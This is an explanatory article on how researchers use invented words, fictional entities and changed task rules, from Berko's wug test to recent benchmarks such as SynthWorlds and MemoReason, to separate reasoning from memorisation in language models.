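# Invented stimuli as a test of whether language models reason or recall

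## What are invented stimuli, and what are they meant to separate?

An invented stimulus is a test item that researchers make up so that its answer cannot have been in a language model's training data. It might be a question about a person who never lived, or a request for the plural of a word that nobody has used before. Researchers use such items because a correct answer to an ordinary question doesn't by itself show whether the model worked the answer out or had seen it, or something close to it, in training.

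The problem comes from how these models learn. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, and each wrong prediction leads to slight adjustments in the strengths of the connections inside the model, known as its weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of examples in this stage, pre-training, at billions or trillions. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good outputs. What the model retains is stored in its parameters, which nobody can search like a library catalogue. Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders often cannot check whether it included a particular question.

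Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per English token. A common word is often a single token, while a made-up word tends to break into several, which can affect a model's score in ways that have little to do with how well it reasons.

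### Three sources of a correct answer

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built to separate what a model has stored from what it can work out. One of its questions is "Who is the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born?" The answer is George Vancouver.

A model could answer by memorisation, drawing on earlier exposure to the same test item or nearly the same one. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test items or their answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model pieces an answer together from similar questions without having the general ability the test is meant to measure.

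Background knowledge consists of stored facts and patterns that help with a task without being its answer, for example that Reynolds was born in Vancouver or that cities are often named after people. Gu and colleagues distinguish knowledge about particular named things from general knowledge, such as arithmetic or the idea of a university. Changing the names in a question makes the knowledge about particular things useless but leaves the general knowledge in place.

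The third source is reasoning that carries over to new cases. Here, that means finding the birthplace and then finding whom it was named after, which works for any person and any city once the facts are available. The invented version of the question replaces Reynolds with Derek Veylan, born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. A model given the relevant documents can still answer, but only by combining the two facts. Most real answers probably draw on all three sources, and an invented stimulus removes memorisation and much of the background knowledge to test how well the model answers without them.

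### The wug study

The method predates language models by decades. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psychologist Jean Berko tested whether young children have rules for word endings or only a stock of words they have heard. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, so Berko invented words such as "gutch", whose plural a child could form only by applying a rule. The words followed English sound patterns and appeared on 27 picture cards. The famous one shows a birdlike animal, then two of them. The experimenter read out that this was a wug and that now there was another one, and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Nineteen preschoolers aged four and five and 61 first-graders, the oldest of them seven, took the full test. Twelve adults also took it, and their answers set the standard for correct answers.

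Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs", and 90% said that a man who knows how to zib is "zibbing". Berko also included a few real words. The children gave the correct plural of "glass" 91% of the time, but only 36% could give the plural of "tass", a made-up word on the same pattern. Most of the others repeated "tass" unchanged. Similarly, 73% said "melted" but only 33% said "motted". Berko concluded that the children added an s or z sound to make a plural unless the word already ended in a similar hissing sound, in which case they left it alone. They knew the word "glasses" but had not yet learned the rule behind it, so a test with only real words would have made it look as if they had the adult system.

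A child who says "wugs" must be using a rule, because the child has never heard the word and so has no stored plural to repeat. The children in Berko's study answered willingly, and even their mistakes followed a pattern. Berko argued that they might have refused to answer if knowing English were only a matter of storing words.

A correct plural for an unheard word shows that a speaker or a model can extend a pattern beyond stored cases, but it does not show whether they do so by applying a rule in the grammarian's sense. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, point out that for a regular pattern, applying a rule and copying a similar stored example give the same answer ("wug" is like "bug", hence "wugs"). To separate the two, they gave made-up adjectives to GPT-J, an older model with public training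 data, and recorded whether it preferred to form nouns with -ity or -ness. They then compared its choices with those of two kinds of simpler program, one that learns rules and one that goes by similarity to stored words. On adjectives in -able and -ish, which behave regularly, both kinds matched GPT-J equally well. On adjectives in -ous, which do not, the best similarity program agreed with about 70% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule program with about 66%; for -ive the margin was narrower.

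Researchers have since given versions of Berko's test to language models. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) found that ChatGPT did worse than people and was biased towards real words. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested six models and 160 people in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with items such as "mucumber" and "rospital". BERT, a much older model, got almost nothing right. The other five did about as well as people overall, and in English Mistral formed every plural correctly while people averaged 84.8%. Some of the people, given "fomputer", typed a form of "computer". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the same logic to units smaller than words. It uses made-up tokens that differ only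 in one numerical property to test whether that property governs the model's choice between "a" and "an".

### The inference and its two premises

The step from a score on invented items to a conclusion about reasoning rests on two premises:

1. The model cannot retrieve the answer, because neither the item nor a close copy of it was in the training data.
2. The invented item calls for the same reasoning as its familiar counterpart, and is no harder in itself.

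If both hold, a model with transferable reasoning should do about as well on the invented items as on the familiar ones, and a model that relies on memory should do worse.

To make sure the models had nothing to retrieve, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) searched a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens for each of its made-up terms, in four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any term that turned up. This is good evidence that the remaining terms were new to the models, but a search for exact matches misses paraphrases, and most of the models tested had been trained on other collections.

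Keeping the reasoning the same takes even more care. Gu and colleagues generate the real and the invented documents from one network of facts, so that the sentences have the same structure and only the labels differ. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale, or the invented version would lose a clue that the real one has. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks and added a comprehension check. Alongside sums in base 9, they asked the model which number comes next in base 9, to see whether it had understood the changed rule. They are less strict about ruling out retrieval, and acknowledge that base-9 addition is not new and may well occur in training data. Their comparison only requires it to be much less common than base-10 addition.

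Success on invented items can rule out recall. If a model had no answers to retrieve but still reliably got many items right, it has some procedure that extends to new cases. Odd wording or awkward tokens do not weaken this conclusion much, since they would normally make the task harder, but a leaked cue would. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, convinced many experts that he could do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Mitchell retells the case as a lesson in control experiments, because Hans had been reading faces, a real skill that works on any sum but involves no arithmetic.

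Failure is much harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues note that the chain of reasoning may be too difficult for the model whatever names are used, or the model may lack the background knowledge it usually relies on. It may also have misread the instructions or had trouble with the format. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the behavior observed on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes by cheating without knowing the material and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from AI using false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that has only been pre-trained may be unable to reply in the test's format,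 yet show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Berko could draw a conclusion from the failures on "tass" only because the same group of children had correctly formed the plurals of "wug" and "glass". They understood the task and knew a real word with the same ending, so the most likely remaining explanation was that they lacked the plural rule for such words.

### Kinds of invented stimulus

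A nonce entity is a word, person, place or thing made up for a test. Examples are the wug and Caleb Ardent, who replaces the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in the invented documents of *SynthWorlds*.

A counterfactual variant keeps a familiar task but changes one of its usual rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8.

Obfuscation replaces the meaningful names or letters in a problem but keeps its rules. In one type of puzzle, if "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis gave models puzzles of this type with symbols in place of letters. In an alphabet that runs % & # @ +, for instance, if "% & #" changes to "% & @", then "& # @" should change to "& # +". *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to training by replacing named people, places and events with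 placeholders throughout the pre-training text, so that the model never learns to connect facts with names.

A question with a fabricated premise calls for a different response, because it treats something false or non-existent as real and leaves nothing to work out. Jung and Gonen turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", a subject nobody has studied. A model asked for the field's main advantages should say that it knows of no such field, which is called abstention. Describing the advantages would be confabulation, or stating made-up details as if they were known facts.

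With planted facts, researchers deliberately put the invented material into the training data, which reverses the usual arrangement. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on web-style documents about invented events and paired the documents with questions about those events. Since the facts exist nowhere else, the researchers know where the model got them, and they can study separately whether it has learned a fact and whether it has memorized a passage word for word.

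### The familiarity gap and the error ratio

The simplest way to compare a model's results on familiar and invented items is the familiarity gap, which is the score on familiar items minus the score on matched invented items. Gu and colleagues call the same difference the "knowledge advantage gap". *MemoReason* (2026), which pairs factual tasks with fictitious ones of identical structure, reports accuracy drops of up to 15.7% on the fictitious tasks. Wrong answers on those tasks rarely repeated the real-world fact, so the models were not just copying what they remembered.

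The error ratio is instead the error rate on invented items divided by the error rate on familiar ones. The two measures can give very different impressions, as some made-up scores show.

| Model | Familiar items correct | Invented items correct | Familiarity gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 15 / 5 = 3.0 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |
| C | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 90 / 88 = 1.02 |
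| D | 99% | 97% | 2 points | 3 / 1 = 3.0 |

Models A and B have the same gap, but invented material triples A's errors and increases B's by only a quarter. Model C fails at nearly everything, including the familiar task, so its accuracy can barely fall when the names change. This gives it a tiny gap and a ratio close to 1, which could be mistaken for evidence that familiarity doesn't affect its performance.

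The ratio, in turn, is unreliable when a model makes very few errors. On a test of 100 questions, D's ratio of 3 comes from three errors against one, and if D had got that one right, the ratio would be undefined. Neither number is very informative without the two scores used to calculate it.

In Berko's figures, the gap is 55 points and the error ratio is about 7 for "glasses" and "tasses", compared with 40 points and about 2.5 for "melted" and "motted". She also tested the children on the real past tense "rang". Only 17% got it right, so a made-up verb matched to it could have shown a gap of at most 17 points.

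## Can models reason about people and places that do not exist?

Language models can draw correct conclusions about things that do not exist, and the best of them could do so to some extent in 2022. It is harder to say how much better the same models do when the people and places are real, and why.

Saparov and He (2022) presented an early test in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Their program, PrOntoQA, generates small logic puzzles about made-up creatures such as wumpuses and tumpuses. Each puzzle lists some rules ("Wumpuses are impuses", "Impuses are brown") and puts one character in a category, and the model has to decide whether that character has a certain property. A solution takes one, three or five steps, or hops, all using the same kind of inference. For example, if Alex is a wumpus and all wumpuses are impuses, then Alex is an impus. Because the sentences follow a simple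 grammar, Saparov and He could translate a model's written reasoning back into logic and check every step as well as the final "true" or "false".

Saparov and He added a misleading sentence about an unrelated category to their puzzles so that models could not answer from a single rule. If the question was whether Alex was hot, the puzzle might include "Every yumpus is hot", although Alex was not a yumpus. Without the added sentence, the property in the question appeared in exactly one rule, either with "not" or without it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got nearly every answer right on such puzzles because that rule was enough to answer the question.

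With the loophole closed, InstructGPT still reasoned fairly well one step at a time. In the five-hop puzzles about invented categories, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from what came before. It was weaker at choosing between valid steps. In one puzzle it correctly worked out that Alex, a zumpus, was also a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus. The rule "Every dumpus is not hot" would then have settled the question. Instead, InstructGPT applied the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses, went through several more categories, made up a rule, and concluded that Alex was feisty. When the puzzles listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed, accuracy on five-hop puzzles fell to chance.

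The model did much better with real categories such as cats and mammals, and it did no worse with five hops than with three. Saparov and He think it used its background knowledge to skip steps. They also arranged real words at random, which produced rules such as "All mammals are cats". The model scored about the same on these puzzles as on the wumpus puzzles, or slightly worse. Apparently it was helped by the conclusions being true, and familiar words alone made no difference. The comparison is loose, though, because the true puzzles all came from three hand-written hierarchies, while a random generator produced the others.

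### Conclusions that new information overturns

PrOntoQA's rules have no exceptions, but new information can overturn most everyday conclusions. You may infer that a bird can fly, then take it back on learning that it is a penguin. Logicians call this defeasible reasoning, and *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests it in conversations about invented things. The model might read that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, and should then agree that the Zibber is made of titanium. If the next message describes the Zibber as an exception to the rule, the answer should change. Messages about an unrelated property or a different branch of the class hierarchy should not change the answer. In some conversations two experts disagree, and the model has to side with the one ranked as more reliable in the opening text. A program works out the correct answer after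 every message, giving information about a narrow class priority over information about a wider one.

The names come from a generator that works letter by letter. It uses lists of English nouns and adjectives, among other material, to estimate how likely each letter is to follow the few before it. It keeps separate estimates for the beginning, middle and end of a word, because a sequence such as "ng" ends many English words but begins none. It then picks letters according to these probabilities, with a small chance of combinations that did not appear in the source material. Filters remove real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable runs of consonants. The results include Kitylu, Deraw and Atool. Sadhu and colleagues offer all three as possible kinds of tool, so the filter against real words evidently misses some hints, such as the "tool" in "Atool". Only the names of things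 are invented, while their properties, such as being made of titanium, are real.

The main test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 93% of the easier questions about a simple chain of categories and 70.5% of the harder ones. On general rules with exceptions, it scored 64.3% and 55.1%. Many of the errors followed messages that should have overturned an earlier "yes". Sadhu and colleagues compare accuracy after these messages with accuracy after messages that support the "yes". On the rules with exceptions, the difference for GPT-5.1 was 94 percentage points, and it revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the difference was 67 points, but it fell to 1 point when the model reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its difference was still 67 points.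 When asked separately about the effect of each overturning message, it correctly replied in 95.4% of cases that the message weakened the conclusion. It gave the correct new conclusion in only 20.3% of cases.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and resist evidence against it. That label may be too specific, because a model that just kept repeating "yes" would produce the same difference. The size of the difference also depends on the task. With chains of categories, it shrank to 25 points for GPT-5.1 and disappeared for GPT-5-mini. The order of the questions matters too. On the rules with exceptions, one version of Google's Gemma 4 showed no bias until the researchers asked about a message's effect before asking for the conclusion, and then the difference was 26 points.

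These failures cannot come from remembered facts about Zibbers, because there are none. But all the main conversations use invented names, so the results don't show whether the models would have done better with real ones.

### Why the questions have to match

To find out whether familiarity helps, researchers also need a carefully chosen set of questions about real things. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, and they reworded the passages by translating them into Chinese and back. They then generated 900 new questions about the altered passages, split equally among questions with two, three and four steps. For comparison, they drew 900 questions about real things at random from three existing test sets. The models scored clearly lower on the invented material, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign of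 contamination in the existing sets.

*MemoReason* objects that the difference could come entirely from the questions. The *CofCA* design does not keep the two sets equal in the number of steps, the wording or the position of the evidence, so the invented questions may simply be harder. The invented questions also have no matching real versions, so when a model gets one wrong, nobody can check whether its answer would have been correct for the real version. The older test sets may still have been contaminated, but this comparison could not reveal it.

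### Two worlds built from the same facts

*SynthWorlds*, the source of the question about Ryan Reynolds and Derek Veylan, avoids the problem by deriving both sets of questions from the same facts. Gu and colleagues took the facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as links between two things, such as Ryan Reynolds and his birthplace, Vancouver. Their program started from popular Wikipedia subjects, followed links outward for eleven rounds, and kept the densely connected core. It gave extra weight to rarer kinds of link so that common ones, such as "located in", would not crowd them out.

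A language model then renamed everything. It had to keep related names consistent and fit each new name to the type of thing, so the Nile River could become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion. All dates moved by 39 years, which keeps parents older than their children. The researchers left out heights and populations because a mountain 8,848 metres tall can be recognised as Everest under any name.

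Next, a language model wrote the invented version of each document, and the researchers then had the real names put back in to make the real version. The order matters because a model writing about Austria may add facts about Vienna from its training data, which contains none about Austria's invented counterpart. Finally, the researchers told a model that each invented page was a real subject in disguise, asked it to guess which, and threw out every page it identified correctly. This left 6,290 pairs of documents, at a cost of about $372 in model usage fees.

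Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require two to four linked facts from different pages. They asked four models the questions and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many of its words matched the correct answer.

| What the model had to work with | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Familiarity gap | Gaps of all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 21.4 |
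| Documents from a single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 16.2 |
| All the right documents, mixed with others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −2.0 |

The gap in the first row measures what the models already knew about the real people and has little to do with reasoning, because nobody can say where Derek Veylan was born without a document about him. A single search more than doubled GPT-5-mini's score on the real questions, but the gap also grew. The search tool relied on a language model and worked less well in the invented world, where it found 45% of the documents GPT-5-mini needed, against 56% in the real one. When the researchers supplied the right documents, the gap disappeared and even reversed. GPT-5-mini could combine two facts about Derek Veylan at least as well as two facts about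 Ryan Reynolds, so its disadvantage lay in finding the facts.

In the second task, a model starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links, within 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. Seeing the full text of each page as well raised its success rate to 30.6% in the invented world, but only to 52.3% in the real world, where it already knew roughly how the pages were connected. Even with the text, gaps of 9 to 22 points between the two worlds remained across the six models.

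In the real-world runs, the models' written reasoning included information from outside the pages they had visited. On its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, although Belgium had not appeared on any page it had visited. With links only, GPT-5-mini's reasoning included outside information in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's did in 60%. In the invented world, the figure was zero. This reflects background knowledge rather than memorisation, since the models had presumably never seen these particular routes.

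### Wikipedia articles with the facts changed

*MemoReason*, which appeared in September 2026, found that familiarity still matters when a model has the right document in front of it, which one might not expect from *SynthWorlds*. Its 100 documents are introductions from Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota. The researchers turned each into a template, much as *GSM-Symbolic* had done with school mathematics problems. They marked every name, date and number that could change and wrote down what had to stay true after the changes. For example, if a passage reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and lifespans must stay plausible.

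Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, the questions and the invented names. Fifteen people then reviewed the templates and questions, and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. A solver picked numbers that satisfied all the rules, and the team checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names did not exist. The team also toned down descriptions that would have revealed the original, such as "the greatest sprinter".

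Each document has twelve questions, which combine four kinds of task (looking something up, doing arithmetic, reasoning about dates and drawing other inferences) with three kinds of answer. The answer may change with the names and numbers, stay the same, or be missing from the document, in which case the model should reply that it cannot tell. Nine models answered every question about the real document and about ten invented versions of it, and were told to use only the document they were given.

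| Type of answer | Task | Change across nine models (points) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with the document | Reasoning | −8.1 to −6.5 | −7.8 |
| Changes with the document | Looking up | −9.3 to −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Stays the same | Reasoning | −6.0 to +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Stays the same | Looking up | −3.3 to 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Missing from the document | Reasoning | −5.5 to +4.2 | −1.9 |
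| Missing from the document | Looking up | −2.4 to +2.9 | −1.2 |

All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed, and by very similar amounts. The headline figure of 15.7% comes from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and only on inferences with changed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, fell from 95.67% correct overall to 92.30%. The drop is only 3.4 points because just a quarter of the questions are of the type in the first row, but the invented versions still raised the model's error rate by 78%.

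The second row shows that the invented documents disrupt more than the ability to reason. These questions only require looking up an answer that the document states outright, yet all nine models did worse on them too when the answer changed, and the drop was statistically significant for six. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points on each of the two kinds of question, looking up and reasoning.

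Few of the errors were real-world answers recalled from memory. Among the wrong answers to the reasoning questions in the first row, only 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model, repeated the real answer. Invented names could have kept the models from recalling real answers, so the researchers also gave four models documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share of wrong answers that repeated the real answer was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

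They also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% with nothing replaced to 91.88% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.30% with everything replaced. Six of the seven models in this experiment scored lowest when between 50% and 80% of the names and numbers were replaced. A likely reason is that a partly changed document contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by putting a real astronaut on a mission that never flew. A wholly invented document has no such conflicts. But the recovery with full replacement is only 0.42 to 0.87 points and could be chance.

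More reasoning before answering did not close the gap either. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to medium effort, its accuracy rose from 90.75% to 94.25% on the real documents and from 87.65% to 89.90% on the invented ones. That removed 38% of its errors on the real documents but only 18% on the invented ones. High effort lowered both scores and left the gap at 4.4 points. None of the changes in the gap was statistically significant. Similarly, of the two versions of OLMo-3-7B, the one trained to reason step by step scored 15.0 points higher than the other on real reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on invented ones.

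One of the OLMo answers suggests why. Asked how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of a council in 1949, the version without step-by-step reasoning answered 9, while the other wrote out the subtraction and got 11. Subtraction errors don't depend on whether Velanthor exists, so a model that stops making them improves on both kinds of document, and any gap between the two kinds remains.

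### What could cause a gap without copied answers?

Both studies tested both GPT-OSS models, with opposite results. When given all the right documents, GPT-OSS-20B scored 10.3 points higher on the invented questions of *SynthWorlds* than on the real ones. On *MemoReason*, it scored 3.1 points lower on the invented documents. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge of the real subjects interfered with their reading in *SynthWorlds*. The scoring may also have contributed. *SynthWorlds* counted matching words, which penalises a model that writes "USA" where the answer key has "United States". An invented country has only one name, so its questions avoid this problem. In *MemoReason*, a language model judged whether answers that did not match the key exactly meant the same thing.

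The most important difference may be in the real documents. In *SynthWorlds*, a language model wrote them for the test, so the subjects were familiar but the text was new. *MemoReason* uses actual Wikipedia introductions, which were probably in most models' training data. Its gap may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the passages themselves, as well as with the people and places in them.

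Memory can raise a model's score even if the model never copies a remembered answer. In a real document, the text and the model's stored knowledge agree, so if the model misreads a date or loses track of who founded what, its knowledge can correct the error. With an invented document, it has no such knowledge to draw on, so it makes an ordinary mistake rather than giving the real-world answer. This would explain why the drop in scores is largest where the answer itself is new, and why it extends to questions that only require looking something up. It also fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the invented version wrong 5.5% of the time when it was right about the real document, but got the real document wrong only 2.1% of the time when it was right about the invented version. However, the researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they leave the mechanism open.

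Invented names may also just be harder to read and tell apart. On questions whose answers stayed the same, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates did. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, however, the drop came from changing the numbers and dates, which lowered its score by 4.5 points even though every name in the document was still real. Unfamiliar names cannot explain that result, but a conflict with stored knowledge could. The cause may well differ between models.

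If exposure in training helps, the gap should be wider for documents whose names occur often in the training data. The researchers counted how often the names in each document occurred in the public training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think and found no clear relationship with the size of the gap (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). This is fairly weak evidence against the simplest version of the idea, because all 100 documents are about famous subjects. A stronger test would add true documents about people and places that hardly anyone has written about.

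## Do models still succeed when the rules of a familiar task are changed?

In 2023, the best language models did much worse on familiar tasks when researchers changed one of the rules, although they usually beat chance. By December 2026, the best models could work out the rules of games with no instructions, as long as the software around them let them keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

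A model reading about an invented person such as Derek Veylan has no stored facts to use, but its usual method still works. In a counterfactual variant, which changes the rules of a familiar task, the usual method leads to a wrong answer, so the model also has to avoid using it. Researchers often know in advance what that wrong answer will be, and can check how often the model gives it.

### Eleven tasks, each with one rule changed

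Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks and changed an assumption in each, while trying to keep the method of solving it the same. The simplest case is addition in base 9, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 62, you first add 7 and 2 to get nine, which is written as 10 in base 9, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms the result, since 27 becomes 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum, 81, is 100 in base 9.

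Base-9 addition uses the method children learn for base 10, but carries at nine instead of ten. A model that ignores the instruction will answer 89, which cannot be a base-9 number because it contains a 9. Sums such as 23 + 14 can't reveal this mistake because the answer is 37 in both bases.

Each task had its own check of whether the model understood the changed rule. In base 9, for instance, the number after 38 is 40, so a model that answers 39 is still counting in base 10.

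| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number |
| Running programs and writing programs (two tasks) | Python, which numbers list positions from 0 | "ThonPy", which numbers them from 1 | Run a very simple program |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Another word order | Restore simple sentences to English order |
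| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that contradict it | Say which version of a premise is true |
| Locating objects on a map | Usual compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | State the new directions |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Also draw a line at the top |
| Fingering guitar and ukulele chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string |
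| Naming a note in a famous melody | Usual key | Another key | Name a note of the new scale |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where these pieces start |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Numbers all the same or all different | Numbers neither all the same nor all different | Judge whether a set is valid |

Checking whether a model has understood the changed rule works better for some tasks than for others. In ThonPy, one check asks for item 4 of the string "qrstu", which is "t" if you count from 1 and "u" if you count from 0. Answering still requires running a program, so a failure could come from either the new rule or the programming. The check in the drawing task separates these causes better. If the model draws the line on the correct side, it has understood the instruction to turn the picture over, and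 any remaining errors come from drawing the object that way.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2, all from the first half of 2023. Their scores fell substantially on the changed tasks, whether or not the prompt told them to think step by step. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding cannot explain most of its losses. When it had to draw a house or a penguin upside down, it sometimes put the line in the right place but left the object upright. GPT-3.5 produced working code for about 99% of the upright drawings but only 62% of the upside-down ones.

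Those scores come from early chatbots, but the details are still useful. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 all the time, so the models had probably seen far more of them. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain the result, because it would make bases 9 and 11 the easiest, and base 16 also needs six extra digits. The results for guitar chords were similar. The models did best with drop D, a retuning popular with guitarists, and for the less common tunings their scores generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. PaLM 2 even did better with north and south swapped than with the normal directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had seen plotting software in which the vertical axis runs downward.

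Frequent exposure may help a model by letting it store particular answers or by giving it more practice with the procedure. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving GPT-4 three- and four-digit addition problems. As the numbers got longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They attribute this to memorised answers, since looking up a stored answer gets no harder as the sum gets longer. I don't think the results favour that explanation over more practice.

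There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for most of their sums to appear in any text. A well-practised method of carrying would therefore explain the slow decline at least as well as recall of memorised sums.

The changed tasks may also have been harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol. Musicians often find a note in an unusual key by recalling it in the usual key and then shifting it, which takes two steps instead of one. Other changes may have been too easy. If a logic puzzle about dogs becomes one about headphones, a model can change the headphones back to dogs, solve the familiar puzzle, and then swap the words again. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why scores on the altered logic puzzles stayed fairly high.

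Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic between the usual and changed rules but did not close it, and the improvement levelled off. In most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones, which suggests that the usual scores did not reflect only stored answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and their results support that better than the view that models only reason or only recite.

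### A later test with rare kinds of sums

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, ran a similar comparison on OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters whose training data the public can search. They rewrote school mathematics problems with longer numbers, with decimals, or in base 2. Accuracy fell from 82.0% on the ordinary problems to 25.6% on the rewritten ones. The lower figure combines all three changes, and longer numbers make sums harder, so the drop is larger than the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

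The same study found a larger drop in accuracy when the model reasoned step by step. On bare formulas, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 39.3% with written steps and from 33.3% to 11.3% without them. Li and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning increases reliance on memorised patterns. But without written steps, accuracy could fall by at most 33.3 percentage points. The model lost 56% of its correct answers with written steps and 66% without them, so by that measure the steps made it slightly more robust.

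OLMo 2 is a small model, so its scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would do in base 9. Games with unknown rules provide better evidence about those models.

### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

Researchers disagreed over whether a model that fails letter puzzles when a rule is changed lacks the ability being tested or some lesser skill that the task also needs. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings of the "abc changes to abd" type. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of them without any worked examples. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

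These letter puzzles all depend on the alphabet, one of the most common sequences in written text, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated them with reordered alphabets in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For example, if the new alphabet begins x y l k w b f z, changing "x y l k" to "x y l w" replaces the last letter with the next one in that alphabet, so "l k w b" should change to "l k w f". A model that uses the normal alphabet instead will write "l k w c", because c normally follows b.

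People still did well on the new puzzles, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. As in the base-9 test, Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension, here by asking the models to name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. The models usually could, so they had understood the instructions.

Webb and his co-authors replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They argued that the altered puzzles require a model to track positions in an unfamiliar list, and that because language models are bad at counting, a model could fail a puzzle even if it saw the analogy. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which can store the new alphabet as a list and count positions in it accurately. With this help, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

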